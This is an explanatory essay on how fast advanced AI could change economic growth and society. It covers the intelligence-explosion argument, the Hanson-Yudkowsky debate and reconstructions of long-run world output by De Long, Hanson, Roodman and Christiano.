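# How fast machine minds could change the world: the evidence on speed and its limits

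## What the question is and the measures it needs

The substrate of thinking is the physical system that does the thinking, such as nerve cells in people and other animals or chips in a computer. Until recently, human brains did nearly all the planning, designing and judging that economic life depends on, with writing, libraries and calculators as aids. Artificial intelligence (AI) could move much of that work onto machines, which differ from brains in ways that affect the pace of change: people can run them faster, copy them and redesign them. Serious estimates of how quickly economic and social life would then change range from an economy that doubles in size within weeks to one that changes gradually over decades.

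### Where the question comes from

The idea predates any machine that could test it. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about technical progress so rapid that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is not well behaved, for instance because it becomes infinite. Ulam's account is one sentence long and does not mention thinking machines.

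The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". B. V. Bowden had asked on British television in 1962 why anyone would build a machine with a man's intelligence when it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. In reply, Good agreed about a machine of ordinary ability, but thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one.

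Good argued that machine intelligence would increase, but he did not estimate how long each redesign would take or how much harder each would be than the one before. If the difficulty rises steeply enough, improvements will come more and more slowly, and there will be no intelligence explosion.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the human era might end a month or two later, or perhaps only a day or two later. His confidence rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but he acknowledged that single neurons might compute far more than most researchers supposed. In that case, he wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because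 nobody would have managed to automate increasingly complex chip design, and runaway progress would never start.

### Speed, copying and redesign

A nerve cell fires at most about 200 times a second. A modern microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Signals travel along nerve fibres at up to 120 metres a second, while light carries them between processors at 300 million metres a second. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives these figures in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that the research group AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

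A machine whose parts are ten million times faster than the brain's would not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person, because the brain makes up for its slow parts by using an enormous number of them at once. I. J. Good expected computers to have pulse speeds about a million times faster than the brain's, but still concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be massively parallel too. No one knows how much computation a mind requires. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, collected estimates that include 10^11 operations a second for an efficiently designed mind and, at the top of the range, 10^25 for a faithful simulation of a human brain. These two estimates differ by a factor of 10^14, so the same computer might run the first mind far faster than a person thinks and the second far slower.

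Sotala calculates that a mind only 10% faster than its rival gains more than an extra month of thinking every year. Vinge was more skeptical of what speed alone could do. He asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight, and he plainly doubted it.

Copying affects how many minds can work at once. A human worker takes nine months to gestate and then two or three decades to become productive, and Sotala cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising an American child to eighteen. A trained digital mind can be duplicated for the price of access to the hardware that runs it. The copy starts with everything the original had learned, whereas a baby, Bostrom points out, remembers nothing of what its parents knew. A thousand copies can work on a thousand cases at once, but they cannot do much to shorten a chain of steps in which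 each step needs the result of the last. Every copy also needs chips and electricity.

Good's argument depends on the ability to redesign a machine mind. Engineers can alter a program, run the altered version beside the original and keep whichever works better, which is far harder to do with a living brain. The gains can be large even when the hardware stays the same. Sotala reports that performance on a production planning benchmark improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounts for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This is a single, favourable problem, so it is weak evidence of how far the algorithms of a whole mind could improve.

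The properties can also reinforce one another. Sotala describes a "speed explosion" in which digital researchers design faster computers, move onto them and design the next generation in less time. He adds that the process lasts only until it reaches a bottleneck, such as the time needed to build the computers.

### Three speeds

"How fast" can refer to the rise of AI capabilities, the growth of the economy, or change in daily life and institutions. Much of the disagreement about AI comes from treating these as one speed. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. Language models drafted most of the report, its human authors checked it, and the research organisation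 RAND published it. In the report's example, a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

Capabilities can rise quickly while the economy barely grows. If a new system did perfectly, and for free, a kind of work that makes up 5% of all costs, total costs would fall by 5% and output could rise once by about the same amount. If the developer used the system only inside its own laboratory, output would hardly rise.

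Daily life can also change faster than measured output. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, as Sarma and colleagues note, but national accounts mostly record what people pay for, and the service was then free. Conversely, an economy could grow very fast by building chips, power stations and data centres used mainly to build more of the same, while schools, courts and planning offices work at their old pace.

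Each speed needs its own measure. One measure of capabilities is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and the system itself may take more or less. A 50% time horizon of one hour means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, put the 50% horizon of the model Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours in December 2025, and newer models have since passed it. Another measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The score has no natural zero, so using it to call one model "10% more capable" than another means little. Neither measure converts into economic growth,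 and a time horizon can double in a year in which output grows by 3%.

### The arithmetic of growth

For the economy the usual measure is gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A growth rate becomes easier to picture as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its present rate. Something that grows at a rate g is (1 + g)^t times its original size after t years. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for t gives

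doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g),

where ln is the natural logarithm and 2% growth means g = 0.02.

| Growth a year | Doubling time | Size after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 1.6 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

The last row marks a common threshold. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as growth of gross world product above 30% a year. His shorter summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), compares this with the roughly 3% a year that the world economy has averaged since 1900. The 30% threshold is a convention, and growth of 20% a year would also be far outside modern experience.

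All the rows of the table describe exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate and the doubling time stay constant. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 16 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before (16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on), infinitely many doublings fit into 32 years. After t years, the quantity is 32/(32 − t) times its original size. It has grown 32-fold after 31 years, and it passes a thousandfold with about 12 days left and a millionfold with about 17 minutes left. A quantity growing exponentially with the same first doubling would have quadrupled by year 32.

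A hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, which no real quantity can do, so any hyperbolic trend must break down at some point. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, and the curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) notes that this date is about a month away and the population is still finite. The same paper extends a recent model of AI research that, under some assumptions, also reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers who built the model treat that date as the point where it stops working, not as a forecast.

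*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that output cannot become infinite but could still accelerate strongly before energy supply, cooling or the limits of chip miniaturisation slowed it down. In practice, it matters how much output could grow before reaching the first such limit, and we cannot determine that from the growth curve alone.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes doubling time from generation time, which is how long one turn of a feedback loop takes. Suppose each generation of AI takes a year to build, and capability doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but capability is still finite on any given date. A true singularity requires the generation time to keep shrinking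 too, and according to the paper, the time needed to train a new model will probably reach a minimum. On this account, faster-than-exponential growth normally happens without a singularity, so whether there will be a singularity is a poor test of whether change will be fast.

Two more terms help describe what holds growth back. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that a 1% change in another causes. For example, if 1% more researchers produce 0.4% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.4. The elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is the percentage by which firms shift their mix of the two when the relative price changes by 1%. A value below 1 means that machines and workers complement each other, somewhat as a taxi and its driver do. In the standard models that *The Economics of p(doom)* reviews, adding machines cannot sustain long-run growth with a value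 below 1 unless technology also makes workers more productive.

A bottleneck is a step or input that stays slow or scarce and so limits the whole, however fast the rest becomes. Amdahl's law, which Sotala quotes for computations split among many processors, also applies to projects. If a fraction f of the time goes on work that becomes n times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times faster. If thinking takes 90% of a project's time and waiting for deliveries, experiments and signatures takes the rest, thinking a thousand times faster makes the project 9.9 times faster, and infinitely fast thinking makes it 10 times faster.

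### The range of answers

The economist Robin Hanson is at the fast end of the range, with a forecast of an economy that doubles in weeks. Doubling every two weeks would multiply output by about 67 million in a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes much slower growth that still comes close to Davidson's threshold. If computers could perform all the essential cognitive work, output growth could rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, which the paper puts at 20–30% a year, or a doubling every 2.6 to 3.8 years. The view of AI as a normal technology, whose effects arrive over decades, is at the slow end. People at both ends can agree that chips switch faster than nerve cells and that software is easy to copy. They disagree about how much of the economy would still be held back by things that do not speed up.

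## Comparisons with evolution, brains and culture

People who expect very fast change often cite as a precedent the speedup that came when animals with brains began to make things. Until then, complicated working mechanisms came only from natural selection, which is slow. A mutation whose carriers leave 1 + s times the average number of offspring has a chance of only about 2s of spreading through its population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) calculates that a mutation with a 3% advantage would take 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. At 25 years to a generation, that is about 19,000 years for one small change, whereas a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day.

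The argument by analogy compares evolution with human design. Natural selection took hundreds of thousands of years or more to build a complex adaptation, while people with language do comparable design work in centuries or less. Design sped up when the work moved from genes to brains, so it could speed up again when thinking moves to faster hardware. Yudkowsky argued along these lines against Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a machine's sudden rise from modest to overwhelming ability.

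### A skeptic at the dawn of language

Yudkowsky's post *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between two observers who have watched the universe up to the arrival of humans but have never met an intelligence. Believer expects brains joined by language to design whole complex machines within millennia, or even centuries. Skeptic takes this to mean that brains might be 50% faster than natural selection, but Believer had in mind about a thousand times faster.

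Skeptic has good evidence. Animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind. The hominids, as the dialogue calls early humans, have so far produced handaxes, which are far less impressive than a dividing cell. Brains also lack ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins in cells, so they seem to have nothing to build with. Chimpanzees share 95% of the hominid genome, so they should do almost as well at anything hominids can do. Believer can offer only one precedent for such a sharp break, the first molecule that copied itself.

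Skeptic turns out to be wrong, but Believer is also too cautious. Believer's boldest forecast is that brains with another billion years of evolution behind them will design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade, but engineers have done this without the extra billion years.

Believer, when pressed to name one factor that could make brains so fast, answers "abstraction". Selection can favor one design over another only when organisms live and die with each of them. A mind can draw a general rule from a few trials and apply it to designs that nobody has built. An engineer who knows that a beam's strength in bending rises with the square of its depth can choose a depth for any span without breaking a test beam of every size. Minds can also reach designs that have no useful halfway stage. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which evolution has produced only a handful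 of times because it cannot develop intermediate forms for the sake of a later wheel.

Abstraction helps explain why brains outpaced natural selection, but it is weaker evidence that machines will outpace brains by as much, because human minds already use it. A machine that had the same thoughts as people, but faster, would reach each experiment sooner but still need just as many experiments. To repeat the gain that brains made over natural selection, machines would have to learn more from each trial than people do.

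### Cascades, cycles and insights

Even if brains were better searchers, it is still surprising that the human line pulled so far ahead of its relatives in a few million years. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky describes ways a steady process can produce a jump. One is a cascade, in which one improvement makes another possible. He guesses that hominids who became good at modelling one another became better at modelling themselves, which led to language, then politics, then selection for outwitting rivals, though he admits that fossils do not show the order. Farming set off a similar chain. Settled trade led to records of debt, and so to writing, while surplus food let some people spend their lives on one subject.

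A cycle is a cascade that feeds its output back in as input. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago stacked uranium and graphite until the pile could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Whether a reaction sustains itself depends on k, the average number of new fissions that one fission causes. If k is 0.9994, one fission leads on average to 1/(1 − k), or about 1,700, fissions before the chain dies out. If k is above 1, the chain grows. Fermi's pile reached k = 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, an increase of about 16,000-fold.

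About 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's pile emerged late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction could not have grown without them. Yudkowsky notes in the 2013 paper that if the pile had reached the same k with the immediate neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. The difference comes entirely from the time between generations of neutrons. Similarly, someone who knew how many further improvements each AI improvement led to would still not know how fast the process would run.

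In the post, an insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. The comparison with uranium fails for insights because every fission resembles the last, while a programmer has to find a new improvement each time. Similarly, nobody can repeat Newton's step to get a calculus twice as powerful. Yudkowsky makes this point himself, and he describes the cascade between apes and humans as evidence from "a sample size of one".

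### What better minds earn

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* frames the question as one of how much further cognitive work we get back from investing cognitive work in better minds. Yudkowsky borrows k as a loose label for this return. If improvement rises only with the logarithm of effort, 1,000 units of work yield 6.908 units of improvement, and adding those to the original thousand raises the yield to just 6.915, so the process stalls. If k is slightly above 1, minds improve at a steady exponential pace, much as the world economy grows. If k is well above 1 and the cycle is short, the result is an intelligence explosion.

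He looks for the answer in hominid evolution, and during the debate he used a wheelbarrow to explain the step from evolution to AI. If a labourer pushes the wheelbarrow at constant speed, a graph of distance against time is a straight line. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, the graph is an exponential curve. Similarly, suppose that steady selection raised intelligence I at a constant rate, so that dI/dt = c. A mind that improved itself, with a force proportional to its intelligence, would follow dI/dt = aI and double its intelligence every (ln 2)/a years. But if each improvement were also harder than the last, in proportion to I, the two effects would cancel and intelligence would rise at a constant rate. So it matters a great deal whether improvements became harder during hominid evolution.

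Yudkowsky sees no sign that each stage of hominid evolution was much harder than the last. Evolution took roughly 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million more to get to *Homo sapiens*. If each stage had been ten times as hard as the one before, the second interval should have been much longer. One objection is that species names are arbitrary markers of mental ability. Yudkowsky replies, with what he admits is some hand-waving, that throat shapes, tools and campfires also seem to improve at a steady or slightly rising rate.

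His argument from brain size is better. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let a smaller brain do the same work, and extra thinking were worth little, selection would favour the smaller brain because it uses less energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so the extra capacity must have been worth the energy it used, even as the design improved. We can conclude that the returns were substantial, but not how large they were. They may also have levelled off, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people have now.

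Two complications make the record harder to interpret. Selection on brains probably intensified as hominids came to depend on them, so a rising curve could reflect stronger selection rather than easier improvements. There is also an observation selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study how it happened. Yudkowsky compares this to lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes longer than that on average. Among the few who open all five, a ten-hour lock and a hundred-hour lock will have taken about the same time. A step that looks quick in our past may therefore have been very improbable. He thinks the last few million years are too short to contain such a step, because very hard steps should be spread fairly evenly over the history of life.

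The same paper lists evidence on the other side. Giving a fixed chess program exponentially more computing power raises its rating only linearly. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concludes that no single law covers all these cases. His use of the hominid record also assumes that engineers will not find the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* much harder than the earlier ones. He argues that anyone who could build a *Homo erectus* mind would already have most of what a *Homo sapiens* mind requires. That may be true, but engineers have not reproduced abilities in the order they evolved. Chess programs, for example, overtook the best human players without acquiring the general abilities of any animal.

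### Leaks and untested ideas

When a reader asked whether the dialogue *Surprised by Brains* was just a surface analogy, Yudkowsky answered, "It is. If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." He wrote it to counter the habit of dismissing a future because it sounds absurd. Another commenter called it a brilliant parable about possibility with no bearing on probability. That seems right, because a writer who knows how the story ends could as easily write a dialogue in which the enthusiast is wrong.

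Hanson cited a real case of this kind, the work of the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers as tools for making better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it never became radically productive. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson attributed this to most tools needing thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky thought the comparison far-fetched, because a mouse does not improve the brain of the person who designs the next one.

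Hanson's main objection was that innovations spread to competitors. Chimpanzees could not acquire the genes that improved hominid brains, so hominids kept the whole advantage. Human groups copy one another, and he thought this copying was the main reason the gaps between winners and losers were smaller in farming and industry. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and thought Yudkowsky's figure was over 10%. Yudkowsky replied that even if AI systems traded improvements among themselves, people could not install a better cortex in themselves.

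Leaks limit how far one competitor can pull ahead, but they may speed up the whole field, because everyone can build on each discovery. Hanson forecast an economy that doubles in weeks, so his objection counts much more against a lone machine overtaking the world than against rapid change.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which ideas to trust on this subject. Hanson argued that new theories are easy to invent, so forecasters should test them on familiar cases before applying them to remote ones. He relied on concepts from the study of economic growth, which thousands of researchers had checked against data over decades. Yudkowsky answered with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a statistical pattern can break down when the conditions behind it change. Computer chips improved at a regular pace while human engineers, whose neurons never got faster, designed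 them. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect the same pace from engineers who thought a million times faster.

This is a fair point about the direction of change, but Yudkowsky conceded during the debate that he could use his method to predict only that things should speed up, not, for example, that a doubling time should halve. Hanson did offer numbers, but he thought there was a 25% to 50% chance that the historical series behind them would not continue roughly as before.

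### Whether culture was the bottleneck

Pope (2023) raises a later objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden leap in the abilities of AI systems.) He accepts that the human jump was enormous but attributes it to culture. He argues that animals learn throughout their lives, but this learning dies with them and only their genes reach the next generation. He supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, against one step of natural selection. If people hand on just one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. In his view, brains had been improving smoothly, and the leap came when culture let people pass on what they learned.

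Pope argues that AI training doesn't waste learning the way evolution did. Developers put most of their computing power into one long training run, whereas evolution spread its resources over countless short-lived learners, and what they learned was lost when they died. Developers start each new model from scratch, but each uses so much more computing power than the last that recovering the old work would add little. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all earlier models combined would have used about 11% as much as the newest one. Pope still considers rapid acceleration possible through AI systems that do AI research or seek out their own training data, but he expects neither to produce as large a jump as culture did.

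Yudkowsky had considered a similar argument a decade earlier. If people outdo chimpanzees mainly because they are numerous and can accumulate knowledge, then better individual brains explain less of the difference, and the gain may happen only once. He doubted that such a young species had already gained most of the benefits of sharing knowledge. People cannot transfer a complete skill from one brain to another, as computer programs could.

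Pope's figure of 100,000 assumes that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection, and that one ten-thousandth of learning survives. Critics also dispute the history, because if passing on knowledge was so valuable and animals already had the means, it is strange that the gain took so long to evolve. Many animals already pass on more than genes, for instance by teaching their young or, in the case of beavers, leaving them a dam. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches another perform the same action, which seems to equip it to learn by imitation.

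One alternative is that culture became a second evolutionary search, running across many brains at once, and found fire, symbolic language and the division of labour. Another is that a single discovery, perhaps some feature of language, made the other advances possible. Defenders of Pope's account reply that without symbolic language the older channels could carry very little general knowledge. Nobody has shown which version is right. This uncertainty weakens Pope's case for ignoring evolution, which requires us to understand what caused the human jump and see that AI development lacks it, without restoring the original analogy. Critics also doubt that AI learning is free of bottlenecks, since GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, did not carry what a user had taught it into a new conversation.

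### From two cases to a rate

The first self-copying molecule and the human brain each brought a great speed-up, which refutes Skeptic's argument that one cannot happen because nothing like it has happened before. These examples also suggest what to measure in machines, such as how long a trial takes and how much of what one system learns reaches the next, but they do not supply the values. Even for brains, there is no agreed figure for the speed-up. Pope's calculation makes culture 100,000 times faster than genes, while comparing the programmer's day with the 19,000 years that one mutation takes to spread gives a ratio of about seven million. Both are reasonable ways to measure the same transition, but neither uses any data about chips.

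These two cases are also a biased sample, because they come to mind precisely for having changed everything. Yudkowsky mentions an online commenter who classed the singularity with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have a success rate of 0%. Neither set of cases shows how often a new way of processing information appears and speeds things up only a little. To estimate a rate from precedents, forecasters need a longer series of changes and the speed of each. Hanson looked for such a series in the growth of the world economy.

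## What the long-run record of world output suggests

For most of history, nobody measured what the world produced. The Romans took censuses, but according to Asterisk's *GDP*, systematic estimates of national income did not begin until at least the 17th century. Figures for earlier dates are reconstructions based mainly on guesses about the size of the population.

### Turning population into output

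The economic historian J. Bradford De Long built the world output series that Hanson and several later writers use. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long 1998) takes its population figures from the economist Michael Kremer. These rise from 125,000 people in one million BC to 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1, 425 million in 1500 and about 6 billion in 2000.

For income per head since 1820, De Long used estimates by another economic historian, Angus Maddison. For earlier dates, he inferred income from population growth, using a pattern in Maddison's data. Until about the Second World War, each extra $1,165 of average income went with population growth that was one percentage point a year faster. The inference assumes that people had always raised more children when they had more to live on. Population hardly grew for most of history, so the method puts incomes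 close to subsistence. In 1990 dollars, De Long's estimates are $93 a year in 10,000 BC, $138 in 1500 and $6,539 in 2000.

Between 10,000 BC and 1500, estimated population rises about 106-fold, while estimated income per person rises only 1.5-fold. The early part of the output series is therefore essentially the population series in different units, and any error in the population figures also appears in the output figures.

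The modern part of the record depends on a judgement about new goods. De Long reckoned that about three-quarters of world spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800, and he "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth in income since then by four to allow for them. Output grew about 2,200-fold between the year 1 and 2000 with this adjustment, and about 560-fold without it.

De Long observed that nearly all long-run population estimates are close together, but that this does not make them correct. One reason they agree is that they share sources. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found only two serious attempts to estimate world output over the long run, De Long's and Maddison's. Both depend heavily on a population atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. McEvedy and Jones defended their early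 figures by writing that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." De Long is also cautious, and introduces the long-run numbers on *WEEK 2*, a page for his graduate course, as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses" (DeLong 2026).

### Hanson's growth modes

The May 2000 version of Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) describes this history as a sequence of growth modes, long periods in each of which the economy doubles at a steady pace. Hanson used 54 data points, after replacing De Long's oldest population figures with estimates from genetic research, which suggested about 10,000 people two million years ago.

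To join one mode to the next, Hanson combined their outputs x and y with the formula

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

If a is 1, the formula adds the old economy and the new one. A larger value makes the switch sharper, and a value near 0 makes it very gradual. In the best fit, a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. According to Hanson, the first switch was sharper because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, and the second was more gradual because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

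| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size (for comparison) | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 2^7.3, about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2^7.9, about 245 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 2^7.2, about 145 times |

This curve had an average error of 1.7%. A plain sum of four exponentials had an error of 1.8%, and a simple hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004, had an error of 10%. These percentages measure each curve's distance from the estimates, which could easily be wrong by much more. We should also expect Hanson's two better curves to fit more closely, because each has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has two or three.

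Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that its speed-up would resemble the earlier ones. A doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. Dividing that by 2^7.2, 2^7.3 and 2^7.9 gives doubling times of 2.2, 2.1 and 1.4 weeks. Working from unrounded figures, Hanson reported 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3 weeks, and called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

I think most of that precision is an accident of the method.

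One of the three speed-ups compares the growth of animal brains with the growth of the human population, which are different quantities. The other two are similar only because the formula treats industry as a single change. In the sum of four exponentials, which fits the data almost equally well, industry arrives in two steps, and the four speed-ups range from about 4 times to about 270 times. From that curve, Hanson forecasts a doubling time between 0.05 and 4 years. Across both curves, the forecast doubling time therefore ranges from nine days to four years.

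The sample is also tiny. Hanson treats each speed-up as an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Even if he is right, a fourth draw has only a one-half chance of falling within the range of the first three, which implies a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. If we drop the comparison with brains, two draws remain, and the chance falls to one third.

Hanson's published figures changed as he revised the work. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message from June 1998 (Hanson 1998), gave a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of his December 2000 version, he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. In 2008 he wrote in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum article for general readers, that growth might speed up by 60 to 250 times, so that an economy doubling every 15 years would double in a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by those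 factors gives about three weeks to three months. The published range roughly fits a starting doubling time of 6.3 years, the figure in the earlier paper.

### How well the modes predict dates

Hanson tested his curves by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials forecast 35-fold growth in output by 2000, and actual growth was 37-fold. The curve in the table, which he preferred, forecast only 22-fold growth because it put the takeover by industry at about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed. Hanson concluded that such curves predict growth rates more reliably than timing. The four-exponential forecast is impressive, but he chose that family of curves after seeing how the 20th century turned out.

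The date of the next change is even less certain. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. The comparison with brain growth gives 2072, and another way of counting gives dates between 2067 and 2120.

Recent growth provides another check on Hanson's preferred fit, which puts the moment when the old and new modes are equal in 2020. In his formula, the growth rate at that moment is the average of the two modes' rates, or about 5.7% a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year. Hanson's data also include De Long's allowance for new goods, but that added about 0.7 percentage points a year in the 1990s, so including it would not close the gap.

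### One continuous acceleration

Other researchers see a single process that has been speeding up all along, with no separate modes. The hyperbola that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, fitted to world population is the earliest well-known example. They assumed that population N changes according to

dN/dt = aN^(1+k),

and found that k was close to 1, as Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, explains. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to the population itself. It also equals 1 divided by the number of years left before the curve becomes infinite, so growth is 2% a year with fifty years left and 10% with ten years left.

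World population kept up with the curve for decades, and in 1987 Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But the population growth rate had already peaked, at 2.1% in 1968. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) estimates that population began to fall behind the curve in about 1993, some 25 years after that peak. By late 2016, keeping up with the curve would have required growth of 10% a year, roughly ten times the actual rate.

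In 1993, Kremer extended the idea to a million years of population estimates. By his calculation, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size until 1950. His explanation is that more people have more ideas, which raise production and so support more people.

In 2020 David Roodman, writing for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied a more careful version to world output since 10,000 BC. His series begins with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total. The growth rate g depends on output y through

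g = s × y^B,

where s and B are constants. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is above 0, it is hyperbolic. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, which means that each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before.

Real history includes plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman added random shocks that carry forward into later growth. He then simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one of the first twenty, output exploded to infinity by 3000 BC, while in others it had not done so by AD 5000. In simulations that started from actual output in 2019, the median date of explosion was 2047, with a 95% confidence range for that median of 16 years either side. The chance that output would never explode in these simulations was 1 in 10^69.

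That last figure assumes the equation is right, and Roodman's own tests suggest it is missing something. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Similar tests put 1870 and 1913 above the 90th percentile, so the 19th century looks like a break with earlier history. The four data points since 1990 were all unusually low.

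Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model stops being accurate under some conditions, for example because inventions take time to spread. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He concluded that the long-run path is unstable and wrote that he did not know whether most technological progress lies behind us or ahead.

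### The slowdown since about 1960

In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described the same history by listing how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0, rather than by fitting a curve. He used De Long's series without the adjustment for new goods.

| Length of the doubling | Year it ended |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1000 |
| 600 years | 1570 |
| 200 years | 1765 |
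| 100 years | 1860 |
| 40 years | 1900 |
| 40 years | 1940 |
| 20 years | 1960 |
| 15 years | 1975 |
| 20 years | 1995 |
| more than 20 years | unfinished when he wrote |

Up to 1975, each doubling of world output took on average about 55% as long as the one before. Had that continued, the next doubling would have taken about eight years, and output would have become infinite in the early 1990s. That doubling instead took 20 years. In De Long's figures, which also leave out new goods, growth averaged 5.1% a year in the 1960s and 3.3% in the 1990s.

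Christiano acknowledged the slowdown but still thought "the smart money" was on growth eventually accelerating again. He sketched a path on which the economy doubles in 10 years, then 5, then 2, but he had little idea whether it would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. A reader objected that growth had never slowed like this before. The world economy had doubled three times since 1965, while its growth rate had fallen from about 6% to about 3.5%. Before then, growth had almost always been faster after three doublings, so the fastest growth may already be behind us.

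Slate Star Codex's *1960* finds that the doubling time of world output fell along a nearly straight line until 1960, when the trend broke. Had it continued, the doubling time would have reached zero in the early 21st century. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also found that growth over the last half-century was far below the long-run trend. The usual explanation, which Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy adopts, is that extra output stopped leading to larger populations as societies grew richer.

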